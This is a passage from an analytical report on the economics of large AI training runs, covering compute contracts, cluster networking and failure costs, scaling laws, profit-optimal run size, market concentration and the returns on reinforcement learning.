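Smaller companies can also borrow on a larger company's credit. SemiAnalysis describes hyperscalers that sign long contracts with a small cloud company and resell the compute to an AI developer, keeping a share of the revenue. The small cloud company can borrow on very favourable terms because its customer has a top credit rating. The long contract also protects its lenders from most of the risk that rental prices will fall before it repays the debt. A developer willing to sign for five years offers some of the same saving, and may get a lower price in return.

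### Anthropic's purchases

Anthropic's IPO filing describes a very large buyer's compute deals in unusual detail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* tabulates them. Anthropic promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes both sums whether or not it uses the compute. It also took on about $161 billion of rent for TPU equipment from Broadcom, and agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI business, a deal it can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

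The sums grew quickly. In Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, its commitment to Google was $121.3 billion, and its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a total of $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030.

Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, it wrote its own software to spread work across them and told investors that this reduces costs and its dependence on any one supplier. Writing that software is another fixed cost that only a big buyer can easily justify. A company that spends $10 million a year on compute would struggle to recover the cost of making its code run well on four kinds of chip, even if the cheapest were much cheaper than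 the rest. Anthropic is also moving away from relying only on clouds. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases the chips itself, and partners provide land, power and operations.

None of these totals is enough to work out a price per chip-hour. The filing gives neither the number of chips nor the gigawatts, and it doesn't split the Amazon spending between Trainium and other chips. Spread evenly over ten years, $110 billion is about $1.26 million an hour. That would rent 840,000 chips at $1.50 an hour or 420,000 at $3, and the filing contains no evidence for one price over the other. A large total also isn't evidence of a large discount, since a buyer might commit $110 billion at full price to secure supply during a shortage.

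### Savings for a company and savings for a run

Nearly all of these savings depend on how much compute a company buys, or for how long, rather than on how it divides that compute among training runs. According to its filing, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a lower rate applies to all of its work.

Suppose a company rents 900 million chip-hours a year at $2.00 each, and renting 100 million more would lower its rate to $1.95 for all of them. Its bill would rise from $1.8 billion to $1.95 billion, so the extra hours would cost $1.50 each. The company would get the same discount whether it used those hours for one giant training run, a hundred runs of one million chip-hours each, or serving more customers.

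This can mislead anyone who tries to measure economies of scale by comparing runs at different companies. Suppose a start-up pays $3.00 an hour for its one run of a million chip-hours, or $3 million, while the large company pays $1.95 an hour for its run of 100 million, or $195 million. The larger run uses 100 times the compute and costs 65 times as much, which gives a β of about 0.91. But the large company could do the start-up's run for $1.95 million. Within that company, cost is exactly proportional to compute, so all of the apparent saving comes from the difference in the prices the two companies pay.

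The start-up also gets some of the benefit of scale when it rents from a cloud company that buys chips in bulk. How much it gets depends on competition between clouds, which was strong before late 2025 and, according to SemiAnalysis, much weaker in the shortage that followed.

The savings that come from the training run itself are mostly on work that a developer has to do once however long it trains, such as writing the training code and preparing the data. The number of contributors grew more slowly than hardware cost between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which fits this idea, but two models are weak evidence. Larger runs also add costs, because a developer that puts ten times as many chips on one job has to connect them all and keep them all working at once.

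## What makes large runs more expensive per unit of compute?

Most of the extra costs of a large run depend on how many chips work on it at once. A developer could get ten times the compute by running the same cluster for ten times as long. The network would stay the same, machines would fail as often as before, and each FLOP would cost about the same. But few developers can wait that long, so larger runs usually use larger clusters. xAI's Grok 4, for example, took about 246 million H100-hours, which is 51 days on 200,000 chips but almost a year and a half on 20,000.

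### Layers of switches

Chips that train one model together exchange partial results throughout every training step. Short, fast links connect the chips inside a server or rack. Data moves between racks through switches, which can send it from any port to any other. A large current switch has 64 ports that each carry 800 gigabits per second, so one switch can connect 64 chips.

To connect more chips than one 64-port switch can, the builder stacks switches in layers. Each bottom switch uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for links to the layer above. Each top switch can connect to 64 bottom switches, so a two-layer network can hold at most 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the same limit. A third layer raises it to 65,536 chips and a fourth to about 2.1 million. This design, called a fat tree, lets any chip send data to any other at full speed, which requires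 each chip to have its own share of capacity in every layer.

Feng and colleagues price a 64-port switch with 400 gigabits per port at $35,000, and each of the two optical transceivers on a cable at $1,000. At those prices, a three-layer network costs about 1.55 times as much per chip as a two-layer one, and a four-layer network costs 2.1 times as much.

| Layers | Most chips it can join | Switch ports used per chip | Network cost per chip |
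|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 5 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 7 | 2.1 |

Larger clusters need more network layers, which raise the hardware cost of each rack slightly. Feng and colleagues calculate that a three-layer network adds 21.9% to the price of a $3 million NVL72 rack. With the same component prices, two layers would add about 14% and four layers about 30%, so each new layer raises the total hardware cost per rack by 6% or 7%. Because each new layer also allows 32 times as many chips, this increase gives a scale exponent β of only about 1.02.

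Networking adds even less, rising from 19% to 20% of hardware cost at 4,096 chips in the estimate that Cottier and colleagues relied on. If everything else costs the same per chip, hardware cost per chip rises by 1.25% (0.81 ÷ 0.80 = 1.0125). One likely reason the increase is small is that builders of big clusters don't pay for full speed everywhere. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe one such network in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, where the links between groups of racks have 2.8 times less capacity than the chips could use.

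### Cheaper networks

Other designs save money by using fewer layers. In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) worked out the requirements of a $100 billion data centre project with 800,000 GPUs at each of two sites. A fat tree for one site would need four layers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between switches. The cables alone would cost about $5 billion, as much as a builder would normally budget for the site's whole network.

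Builders can shrink a large cluster's network in two ways. They can split each 800-gigabit port into four 200-gigabit ones, which gives every switch 256 ports and creates four parallel networks. They can also connect chip 1 in each rack only to chip 1 in the other racks, chip 2 only to chip 2, and so on, which replaces one network with 72 smaller ones of about 11,000 chips each. With both methods, two layers of switches are enough. The number of switching chips falls by half and the number of links between switches by two-thirds. But data going to a differently numbered chip in another rack has to detour through a rack's internal links, and a broken chip is harder to work around.

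Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, went further and removed the top layer. They put the cost of a conventional network for 30,000 GPUs at $200 million, or about $6,700 per GPU. In the training jobs they analysed, more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data, so most of the full-speed connections went unused. Their design costs 38% to 77% less and trains ordinary models just as fast. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, the chips exchange data more widely, and that traffic takes 8% to 11% longer.

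Feng and colleagues replace a fat tree's layers of switches with a single layer of optical switches, which can join more than 100,000 chips. Using simulations and price lists, they estimate that this design costs less than half as much as a fat tree, even for the most demanding traffic. But broken machines do more damage than in a fat tree, because a job that uses the whole system may have to leave out a row or column of working machines when one breaks. With 0.1% of machines broken, more than 90% of the system stays usable, and the share is lower in larger systems.

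These savings are all calculated or simulated. If builders achieve even half of them, the network of a 100,000-chip cluster will cost little more per chip than that of a 2,000-chip cluster, and networking will barely affect β.

### Time between failures

Most large runs are synchronous, so every chip has to finish a step before any chip starts the next. If one chip fails, the whole cluster stops. The developer has to find the fault, swap in another machine, restart the software, load the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the steps done since it was saved.

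The more parts a cluster has, the sooner one of them fails:

average time between failures = average life of one part ÷ number of parts

If the link between each chip and its switch lasts five years on average, a cluster with 10,000 links loses one every 4.4 hours, and a cluster with 100,000 loses one every 26 minutes. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) cite the latter estimate in *MCCL* as "less than half an hour". If each failure stops the cluster for ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 4% of its time and the larger one 38%.

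Links also drop out briefly and recover, which engineers call flapping. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), which promotes a different network design, reproduces an industry projection of one flap every 3 hours in a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, every 12 minutes at 200,000 and every 48 seconds at 3 million. Some flaps last only milliseconds, so a run would stop less often than links flap.

Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps the developer keeps. Unit cost is inversely proportional to goodput, so a developer with 90% goodput pays 11% more per useful FLOP than one with 100%.

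### Goodput in real runs

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Borrill counts 419 interruptions in that run, or one every 3.1 hours, and Meta reported that more than 90% of the time was productive. Smaller clusters have done both better and worse. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust, which reached up to 97% on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, gives a goodput of 77.0% for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs.

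We can't tell from these three runs how scale affects goodput. The smallest cluster had the lowest figure, but that isn't evidence that adding chips prevents failures. The companies also report goodput differently. Reflection's 77.0% includes 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other work, and excluding them raises the figure to about 83%. ByteDance's 97% is the best result it reached, and Wan and colleagues divide productive time by total elapsed time.

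The strongest evidence that other factors matter more comes from within the Beam run. Reflection relaunched it for the last fifth of the training steps, with changes such as better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% on a cluster of the same size, which cut the cost of each useful FLOP by about 21%. A tenfold increase in scale would save about as much if β were 0.9.

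Goodput also leaves out some of the loss. After each restart, Reflection's chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before they were back to normal. Over the whole run, these slow periods lowered the chips' average speed from 21% of their rated speed to 18%, which made each FLOP about 17% more expensive. Reflection also kept two of the 18 machines in every rack out of the main job as spares and used them for less urgent work in the meantime.

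A fourth run comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who give figures for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and kept 95–97% of its time productive. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 0.29 interruptions a day per 1,000 GPUs, which allows a comparison with the other runs:

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions a day per 1,000 GPUs | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
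| Beam | 6,144 | 0.77 | 77.0% (92.3% after fixes) |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 0.47 | over 90% |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 0.29 | 95–97% |

Meta doubled the number of GPUs between its two runs, yet the time between interruptions fell only from 3.1 hours to about 2.5. One reason is that a few bad machines cause many of the failures. In the later job, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster where operators also had to exclude the same few machines repeatedly. Finding and removing such machines lowers the failure rate per chip, so the simple formula overstates how quickly failures increase.

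Developers of large runs also have more reason to hire engineers for this work. Gaining one percentage point of goodput saves about $0.4 million on the hypothetical $42 million run and about $4 million on one ten times larger, while the engineers cost about the same in both cases.

### Meta's 100,000-GPU test

Salpekar and colleagues come closest to comparing different scales within one company. They estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Restarting also takes longer at that scale, because reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs but 17 seconds with 16,000. If each recovery takes ten minutes, the job is productive for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

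To reduce the time lost to chip failures, Meta split the chips into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and restarts while the other 11 keep training. In a test on 98,000 H100s, each failure stopped the whole job for about three minutes instead of ten. Meta calculates that this would raise productive time to 80%, but the figure is based on a short test because Meta could afford to run the full-scale experiment only once. It had to use 256 GPUs to check that losing a group now and then doesn't harm the model.

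The 18-minute interval between failures is the most uncertain input. At the failure rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes. An 18-minute interval would require a failure rate per server almost three times higher, and Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table applies both failure rates to both methods. It assumes that the price per chip-hour is the same for both jobs, and that the larger job runs long enough to make up its lost time and complete about 3.1 times as many useful FLOP as the 32,000-GPU job, in proportion to its size. The exponent for each result is calculated relative to 96% productive time at 32,000 GPUs.

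| Time between failures | Recovery method | Productive time | β from lost time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | everything stops | 44% | 1.68 |
| 18 minutes | one group restarts | 80% | 1.16 |
| 50 minutes | everything stops | 80% | 1.16 |
| 50 minutes | one group restarts | 93% | 1.03 |

An exponent of 1.68 (top row) would make a run on 100,000 GPUs extremely expensive, while an exponent of 1.03 (bottom row) would barely affect its cost. Developers planning such runs will pay for better recovery methods long before they accept the higher cost, so the true exponent is probably closer to 1.03.

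### Slow machines and idle chips

A machine can also slow down without failing, and this slows the whole run because every chip waits for the slowest one. If one server in 1,000 is slow at any moment, a job on 100 servers has about a 10% chance of including one, and a job on 5,000 servers is almost certain to. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that finds and removes slow machines. In training runs on thousands of GPUs, the system cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10. Goodput would not have shown the problem, because the developer keeps the results of slow steps as well as fast ones.

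Even healthy chips spend time waiting for data. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that training jobs often speed up as expected on a small number of machines, then stop getting faster as more are added. Suppose a step on 1,000 chips takes 9.5 seconds of calculation and 0.5 seconds of communication. With 10,000 chips, the calculation takes 0.95 seconds, but if communication still takes 0.5 seconds, the step takes 1.45 seconds. The run is then only 6.9 times as fast with ten times the chips, so each FLOP costs 45% more.

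Developers avoid most of this waiting by training a larger model on the larger cluster, which gives each chip more to calculate between data exchanges. Gherghescu and colleagues modelled a 100-trillion-parameter model on 1.67 million GPUs and found that waiting would take up about 5% of each step, or 20% for a mixture-of-experts model. These figures assume a perfect network, and they rose to 8% and 25% with simulated congestion.

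GPUs in real clusters don't seem to slow down much because of cluster size alone. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations a second, or roughly 45% of its rated speed. BigScience's GPUs averaged 48% when training BLOOM on a 384-GPU cluster. The two runs used different chips and models, and Meta's figure may not count operations in the same number format, but a big penalty would still be visible in a cluster 250 times larger.

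### Several buildings, several sites

More than 100,000 GPUs don't fit in one building. Meta's test used four buildings close together, and messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Each of the 12 groups of GPUs therefore stayed within one building, and the groups had to exchange results only once per step, about every 20 seconds. The new recovery method did not slow the GPUs down.

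Distance matters more when no single place has enough electricity. Gherghescu and colleagues estimate that their $100 billion project would draw 4.2–4.7 gigawatts. They found no single location in the US with enough spare grid capacity to supply this reliably, so they propose a site on each coast. Data would take 60 milliseconds to cross the country and back. In their model, the chips could keep calculating during this delay if each GPU had 20 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity and no data were lost. With 800,000 GPUs at each site, that requires 16,000 terabits per second between the coasts. They don't estimate the cost of this capacity. If some data has to be resent, the chips have to wait, especially when training a mixture-of-experts model.

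Splitting a run across sites can also save money. A developer that can use several medium-sized sites has more places to look for cheap power and doesn't have to wait for one very large grid connection. Without prices for long-distance links, we can't tell whether the savings exceed the added costs.

### When the whole industry buys more

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes a different kind of rising cost. For small purchases, it assumes that each dollar spent on H100s buys about 10^18 FLOP a year, however much someone buys. It also assumes that the cost per unit rises when the world as a whole invests more, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand quickly. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect from the prices of training runs, though the 35% rise in H100 rents during 2026 is consistent with it.

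A shortage like this raises prices for everyone, so it doesn't make a large run more expensive per unit of compute than a small one in the same month. It matters to a buyer big enough to move the market. Suppose a developer rents 10% of the world's AI chips, and each 1% increase in total demand raises the price by 1%. If the developer doubles its order, total demand and the price both rise by 10%, so its bill rises 2.2-fold, which is a β of 1.14. But its smallest competitor also pays 10% more, so comparing the prices the two companies pay would show no diseconomy.

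### The balance

An invented example combines the main effects. One developer makes a training run, and another makes a run ten times larger on ten times as many of the same chips. Three things differ:

- The larger developer pays 10% less for a chip-hour, before any extra networking.
- Its goodput is 90%, while the smaller developer's is 97%.
- Networking is 20% of its hardware cost, up from 19%.

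The ratio of the two unit costs is:

0.90 × (0.97 ÷ 0.90) × (0.81 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.98

The larger run costs about 2% less per useful FLOP, and β is about 0.99. Lost time and networking have cancelled most of the discount. The result depends heavily on the discount and the goodput, neither of which is well known:

| Discount on chip-hours | Goodput of the larger run | Change in unit cost | β |
|---|---|---|---|
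| 20% | 90% | down 13% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 97% | down 9% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 90% | down 2% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 80% | up 10% | 1.04 |
| none | 90% | up 9% | 1.04 |

With a 10% discount, the larger run has a lower unit cost if its goodput stays above about 88%. All four runs in the earlier table reached that level, although Beam only after its relaunch.

The bottom row describes a company choosing between one giant run and ten smaller ones. It pays the same price per chip-hour either way, but the giant run adds lost time and a bigger network, so each FLOP costs 9% more. A company with very cheap compute can therefore face diseconomies of scale within its own budget. The example leaves out one-off work such as writing the training code, which would lower β slightly.

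A β between about 0.94 and 1.04 is a reasonable guess for runs on up to a few tens of thousands of chips. This guess is based on modelled costs and a few reported runs, and nobody has measured β. At 100,000 chips or more, the evidence is weaker still, and β may be higher if recovery methods don't keep up.

### Measuring the exponent

Measuring β would require records of runs of different sizes that used the same type of chip in the same month. Each record would need to include what the developer paid, the number of chips, the elapsed time and the FLOP in the steps the developer kept. β is the slope of the line obtained by plotting cost against those FLOP, with both on logarithmic scales. A line fitted to one company's runs would show whether size itself makes training cheaper, while a line fitted to many companies' runs would also include the effect of discounts.

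The records would also have to be accurate. If each cost is right to within about 10% and the runs are spread evenly over a hundredfold range of sizes, it would take about 200 runs to tell a β of 0.99 from 1.00, but only a handful to tell 0.90 from 1.00. If the costs could be off by a factor of two, as outsiders' estimates often are, it would take about 11,000 runs and 110 runs, respectively.

Lost time is easier to measure than prices. A company could run the same training job on 8,000, 32,000 and 100,000 chips and count the useful FLOP per chip-hour. At Meta's recent failure rate, the largest job would fail about 29 times a day and the smallest twice, so measuring the lost time would take a few days for the largest and several weeks for the smallest. Developers already keep failure and restart logs. If several of them published those logs for runs of different sizes, using the same definition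 of goodput, researchers could estimate the part of β that comes from lost time without knowing what anyone paid.

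## Does a larger run return more per dollar?

If β is close to 1, ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much. It yields only about 1.4 times the quality, by a common measure of how well the model predicts text, so the larger run returns less quality per dollar. Developers may still profit from such runs, because they train a model once and sell its use many times.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trained on. The usual measure of error is loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, build on the best-known formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

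loss = floor + A ÷ n^α + B ÷ d^α

Here n is the number of parameters, d is the number of tokens in the training data, and A and B are constants. The floor is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues used exponents of 0.34 for n and 0.28 for d, and later estimates range from 0.18 to 0.37. Hao and Merrill settle on about 0.3 for both.

Quality here means 1 ÷ (loss − floor), where the floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, so halving the avoidable error doubles the quality. Training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes about 6 × n × d FLOP. Developers do best to increase parameters and data together, because adding one without the other helps little. Ten times the compute then allows about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, which raises quality by a factor of 3.2^0.3, or 1.41.

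| Exponent α | Quality from 10 times the compute | Quality from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 1.41 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.35 | 1.50 times | 2.2 times |

Quality per dollar therefore falls steeply with scale, and economies of scale in compute would barely slow the fall. With α at 0.3, a run ten times larger gives 86% less quality per dollar if β is 1, and 82% less if β is 0.9. Quality grows as compute to the power 0.15, so the larger run would give more quality per dollar only if β were below 0.15.

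Loss doesn't measure usefulness, though. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. If it were zero, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would be a 20% gain in quality, but if it were 0.6, quality would have almost doubled. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. Better methods account for part of the drop, so these figures can't isolate the effect of compute.

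### Train once, use many times

Two experiments measured how much better models help people at work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), people translated texts using models trained with different amounts of compute, for a flat fee plus bonuses for quality. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised their average earnings by $0.19 a minute, or 16%. In a later experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, and more compute accounted for 56% of the gains. Gains were smaller on tasks where the model had to use tools.

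A gain of 16% is small for a tenfold increase in compute, but it applies to every hour of work done with the model. The gain is worth $0.19 a minute, or $11.40 an hour. If a developer moves from a $50 million run to a $500 million one, the extra $450 million equals the value of the gain on about 39 million hours of translation, or 20,000 people working full-time for a year. If the developer could charge for only a tenth of the gain, it would need 200,000 people working full-time for a year to recover the extra $450 million.

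Larger models also cost more to run. A model with 3.2 times the parameters uses about 3.2 times the compute per answer. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that in late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus and $15 for its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same article relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but didn't release it and used it instead to generate training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. A large run can pay off this way even if no customer uses the large model.

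Epoch AI's formula for output, I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute, implies that doubling a developer's total compute can more than double its output. The formula assumes that doubling inference compute doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies of a model. It also assumes that a developer can use ten times the training compute to cut the inference compute needed for the same output by a factor of 10^c. For example, it can train a small model on far more data than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one.

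Returns increase for any c above zero. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2.8 if c is 0.5, by 4 if c is 1, and by 5.7 if c is 1.5. These increasing returns are compatible with the 1.4-fold gain in quality because c compares training with the other main way of getting better answers, which is to spend more compute on each answer. That method also has steeply diminishing returns.

Cheaper compute for larger buyers matters little compared with this effect. If β is 0.9, doubling the budget buys 2.16 times the compute and raises output 4.7-fold instead of fourfold.

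Epoch AI lists several limits to the argument. Developers can usually trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude, and a model can't produce a token with less than about one FLOP, so returns must eventually stop increasing. The argument also assumes that prices stay the same. If doubling spending quadruples output, and the extra output halves the price, revenue only doubles and the developer earns no more per dollar than before.

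### The push towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If two developers each spend $500 million to train similar models, together they pay $1 billion for work that one could have done for $500 million. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a growing tendency toward natural monopoly in AI. Most of the fixed cost is pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Because one model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, the developer can spread that cost over many industries as well as many users.

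As frontier models get more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose developers together earn $20 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market has room for ten developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the market doubles, it has room for six. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

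Other forces could add to this. Users tend to stay with the product they know, and a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. Network effects helped concentrate the social media market, but Korinek and Vipra expect them to be weak here because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. None of these forces depends on β.

The market looked highly competitive in November 2024. Sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, the top model would have beaten the fourth-ranked lab's best model only 58% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with similar products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one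 more unit, leaving nothing to pay for training. But low prices are weak evidence against later concentration. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

### The most profitable size

Hao and Merrill calculate how large a run a monopolist would choose. Its profit is:

profit = t × (ω × f(q) − δ × t) − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

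The developer sells t tokens of output from a model of quality q. The first bracket is the price per token, where ω × f(q) is the highest price anyone would pay and δ is how much the price must fall to sell one more token. The second bracket counts the FLOP for training (6nd) and for answering customers (2nt), and E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. The function f converts quality into willingness to pay:

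f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ

The parameter γ sets how quickly further improvements in quality lose value to customers. At γ = −1, equal gains in quality add equal amounts to the price. As γ rises, each further gain adds less. At γ = 0 the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price.

Hao and Merrill first find the best number of tokens to sell for a given model, then the amount of data that suits its size, which leaves only the size to choose. This last step has no exact solution, so they prove upper limits on how much the most profitable training budget rises when E doubles. It rises by a factor of at most 2 if γ is 0, and at most 3.6 if γ is −1. The budget can rise when compute gets cheaper because each dollar improves the model more.

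These limits are loose, as Hao and Merrill suspect. If the cost of serving customers is small compared with revenue, the formula has a good approximate solution, in which doubling E raises the best training budget by about 35% at γ = −1 and by almost nothing at γ = 0. The developer still trains a larger model in both cases, because the same money buys twice as many FLOP.

They then ask whether current spending makes sense. In May 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard showed training compute growing by a factor of 5 a year, FLOP per dollar by 1.37, and algorithmic efficiency (how far better methods make each FLOP go) by 3. If γ = 0, the upper limit on compute growth is a factor of 4.11 a year, so developers are spending too much. The observed growth is within the limit only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that demand barely diminishes as quality rises.

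This comparison mixes units, because the limit applies to dollars and the fivefold growth is in FLOP. FLOP per dollar grows 1.37 times a year, so spending on training grows about 3.65 times a year. The corrected value of γ is about −0.62 using the upper limit and −0.82 using the approximate solution. For each γ, the table also gives the increase in the highest price customers would pay if the developer used ten times the compute.

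| Method | γ needed to justify current growth | Price rise from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill's upper limit, compared with growth in FLOP | −0.77 | 30% |
| Upper limit, compared with growth in dollars | −0.62 | 24% |
| Approximate solution, compared with growth in dollars | −0.82 | 33% |
| Approximate solution, if the market also doubles each year | −0.38 | 14% |

The bottom row relaxes the model's assumption that demand grows only because quality improves. This assumption matters more than the choice of units. If the profit available at any given quality also doubled each year as more people took up AI, a much less extreme γ would justify current spending. The −0.77 therefore depends on assuming a fixed market, while AI companies are plainly betting on a growing one.

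A shortage of training data would weaken the case for larger runs. If a developer has already used all the data it can get, the amount of data determines the best model size, and cheaper compute only lowers the cost of training. Hao and Merrill conclude that any growth like today's would then be excessive. They also assume that the developer has no competitors. Competition would lower prices and therefore the return on a large run, but it could also push a developer into a run it would otherwise skip, because its customers might leave for a better model.

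The price of compute is the same at every scale in their model. If the price fell with scale, the next FLOP would cost less than the average one, so a developer would keep going past the point where it would otherwise stop. Richer developers would gain the most, because a small developer would still pay the higher price for its smaller run. But the most profitable run wouldn't grow much. With γ at −0.77 and β at 0.9, it would be about 17% larger than the best run at a constant price. The evidence on discounts and lost time suggests a β between 0.94 and 1.04, which would make the best run between 9% larger and 5% smaller. At its current growth rate, training compute increases by 17% in about five weeks.

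### Reinforcement learning

These scaling laws describe pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that this stage gives much poorer returns than pre-training.

Ord compared the slopes on OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more. That is a c of 0.5 in Epoch AI's formula. For pre-training, Ord cites estimates that 100 times more training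 compute matches 1,000 times more inference compute, a c of 1.5. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by about 100, so a developer would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute to get a similar improvement from reinforcement learning alone.

Reinforcement learning gave developers large returns at first because they started with so little of it. In Ord's example, OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, but this raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. That 9% increase improved the model as much as tripling the length of every answer would have. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, which xAI's launch chart suggests had happened with Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. At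 a constant price per unit of compute, Grok 4's training cost would rise from $490 million to about $2.7 billion.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The objection about the axis is weak because Ord had found a version of the chart with relative values, but he did have few points, all from one company. Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can change the slope. It points to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in which one method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, a common alternative. Doubling Ord's slope would raise c from 0.5 to 1. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over.

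Capabilities have improved faster since developers turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. This is consistent with Ord's explanation that the early gains were cheap.

More recent figures compare the two kinds of training more directly. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that pre-training loss is a poor basis for limits on AI development, partly because reinforcement learning doesn't change it. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. His data, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, include these OpenAI models:

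| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a much larger pre-training run than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so nearly all of its gain came after pre-training. For that generation of models, reinforcement learning returned more per dollar. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason at length, and it might have gained more from that training than GPT-4o did.

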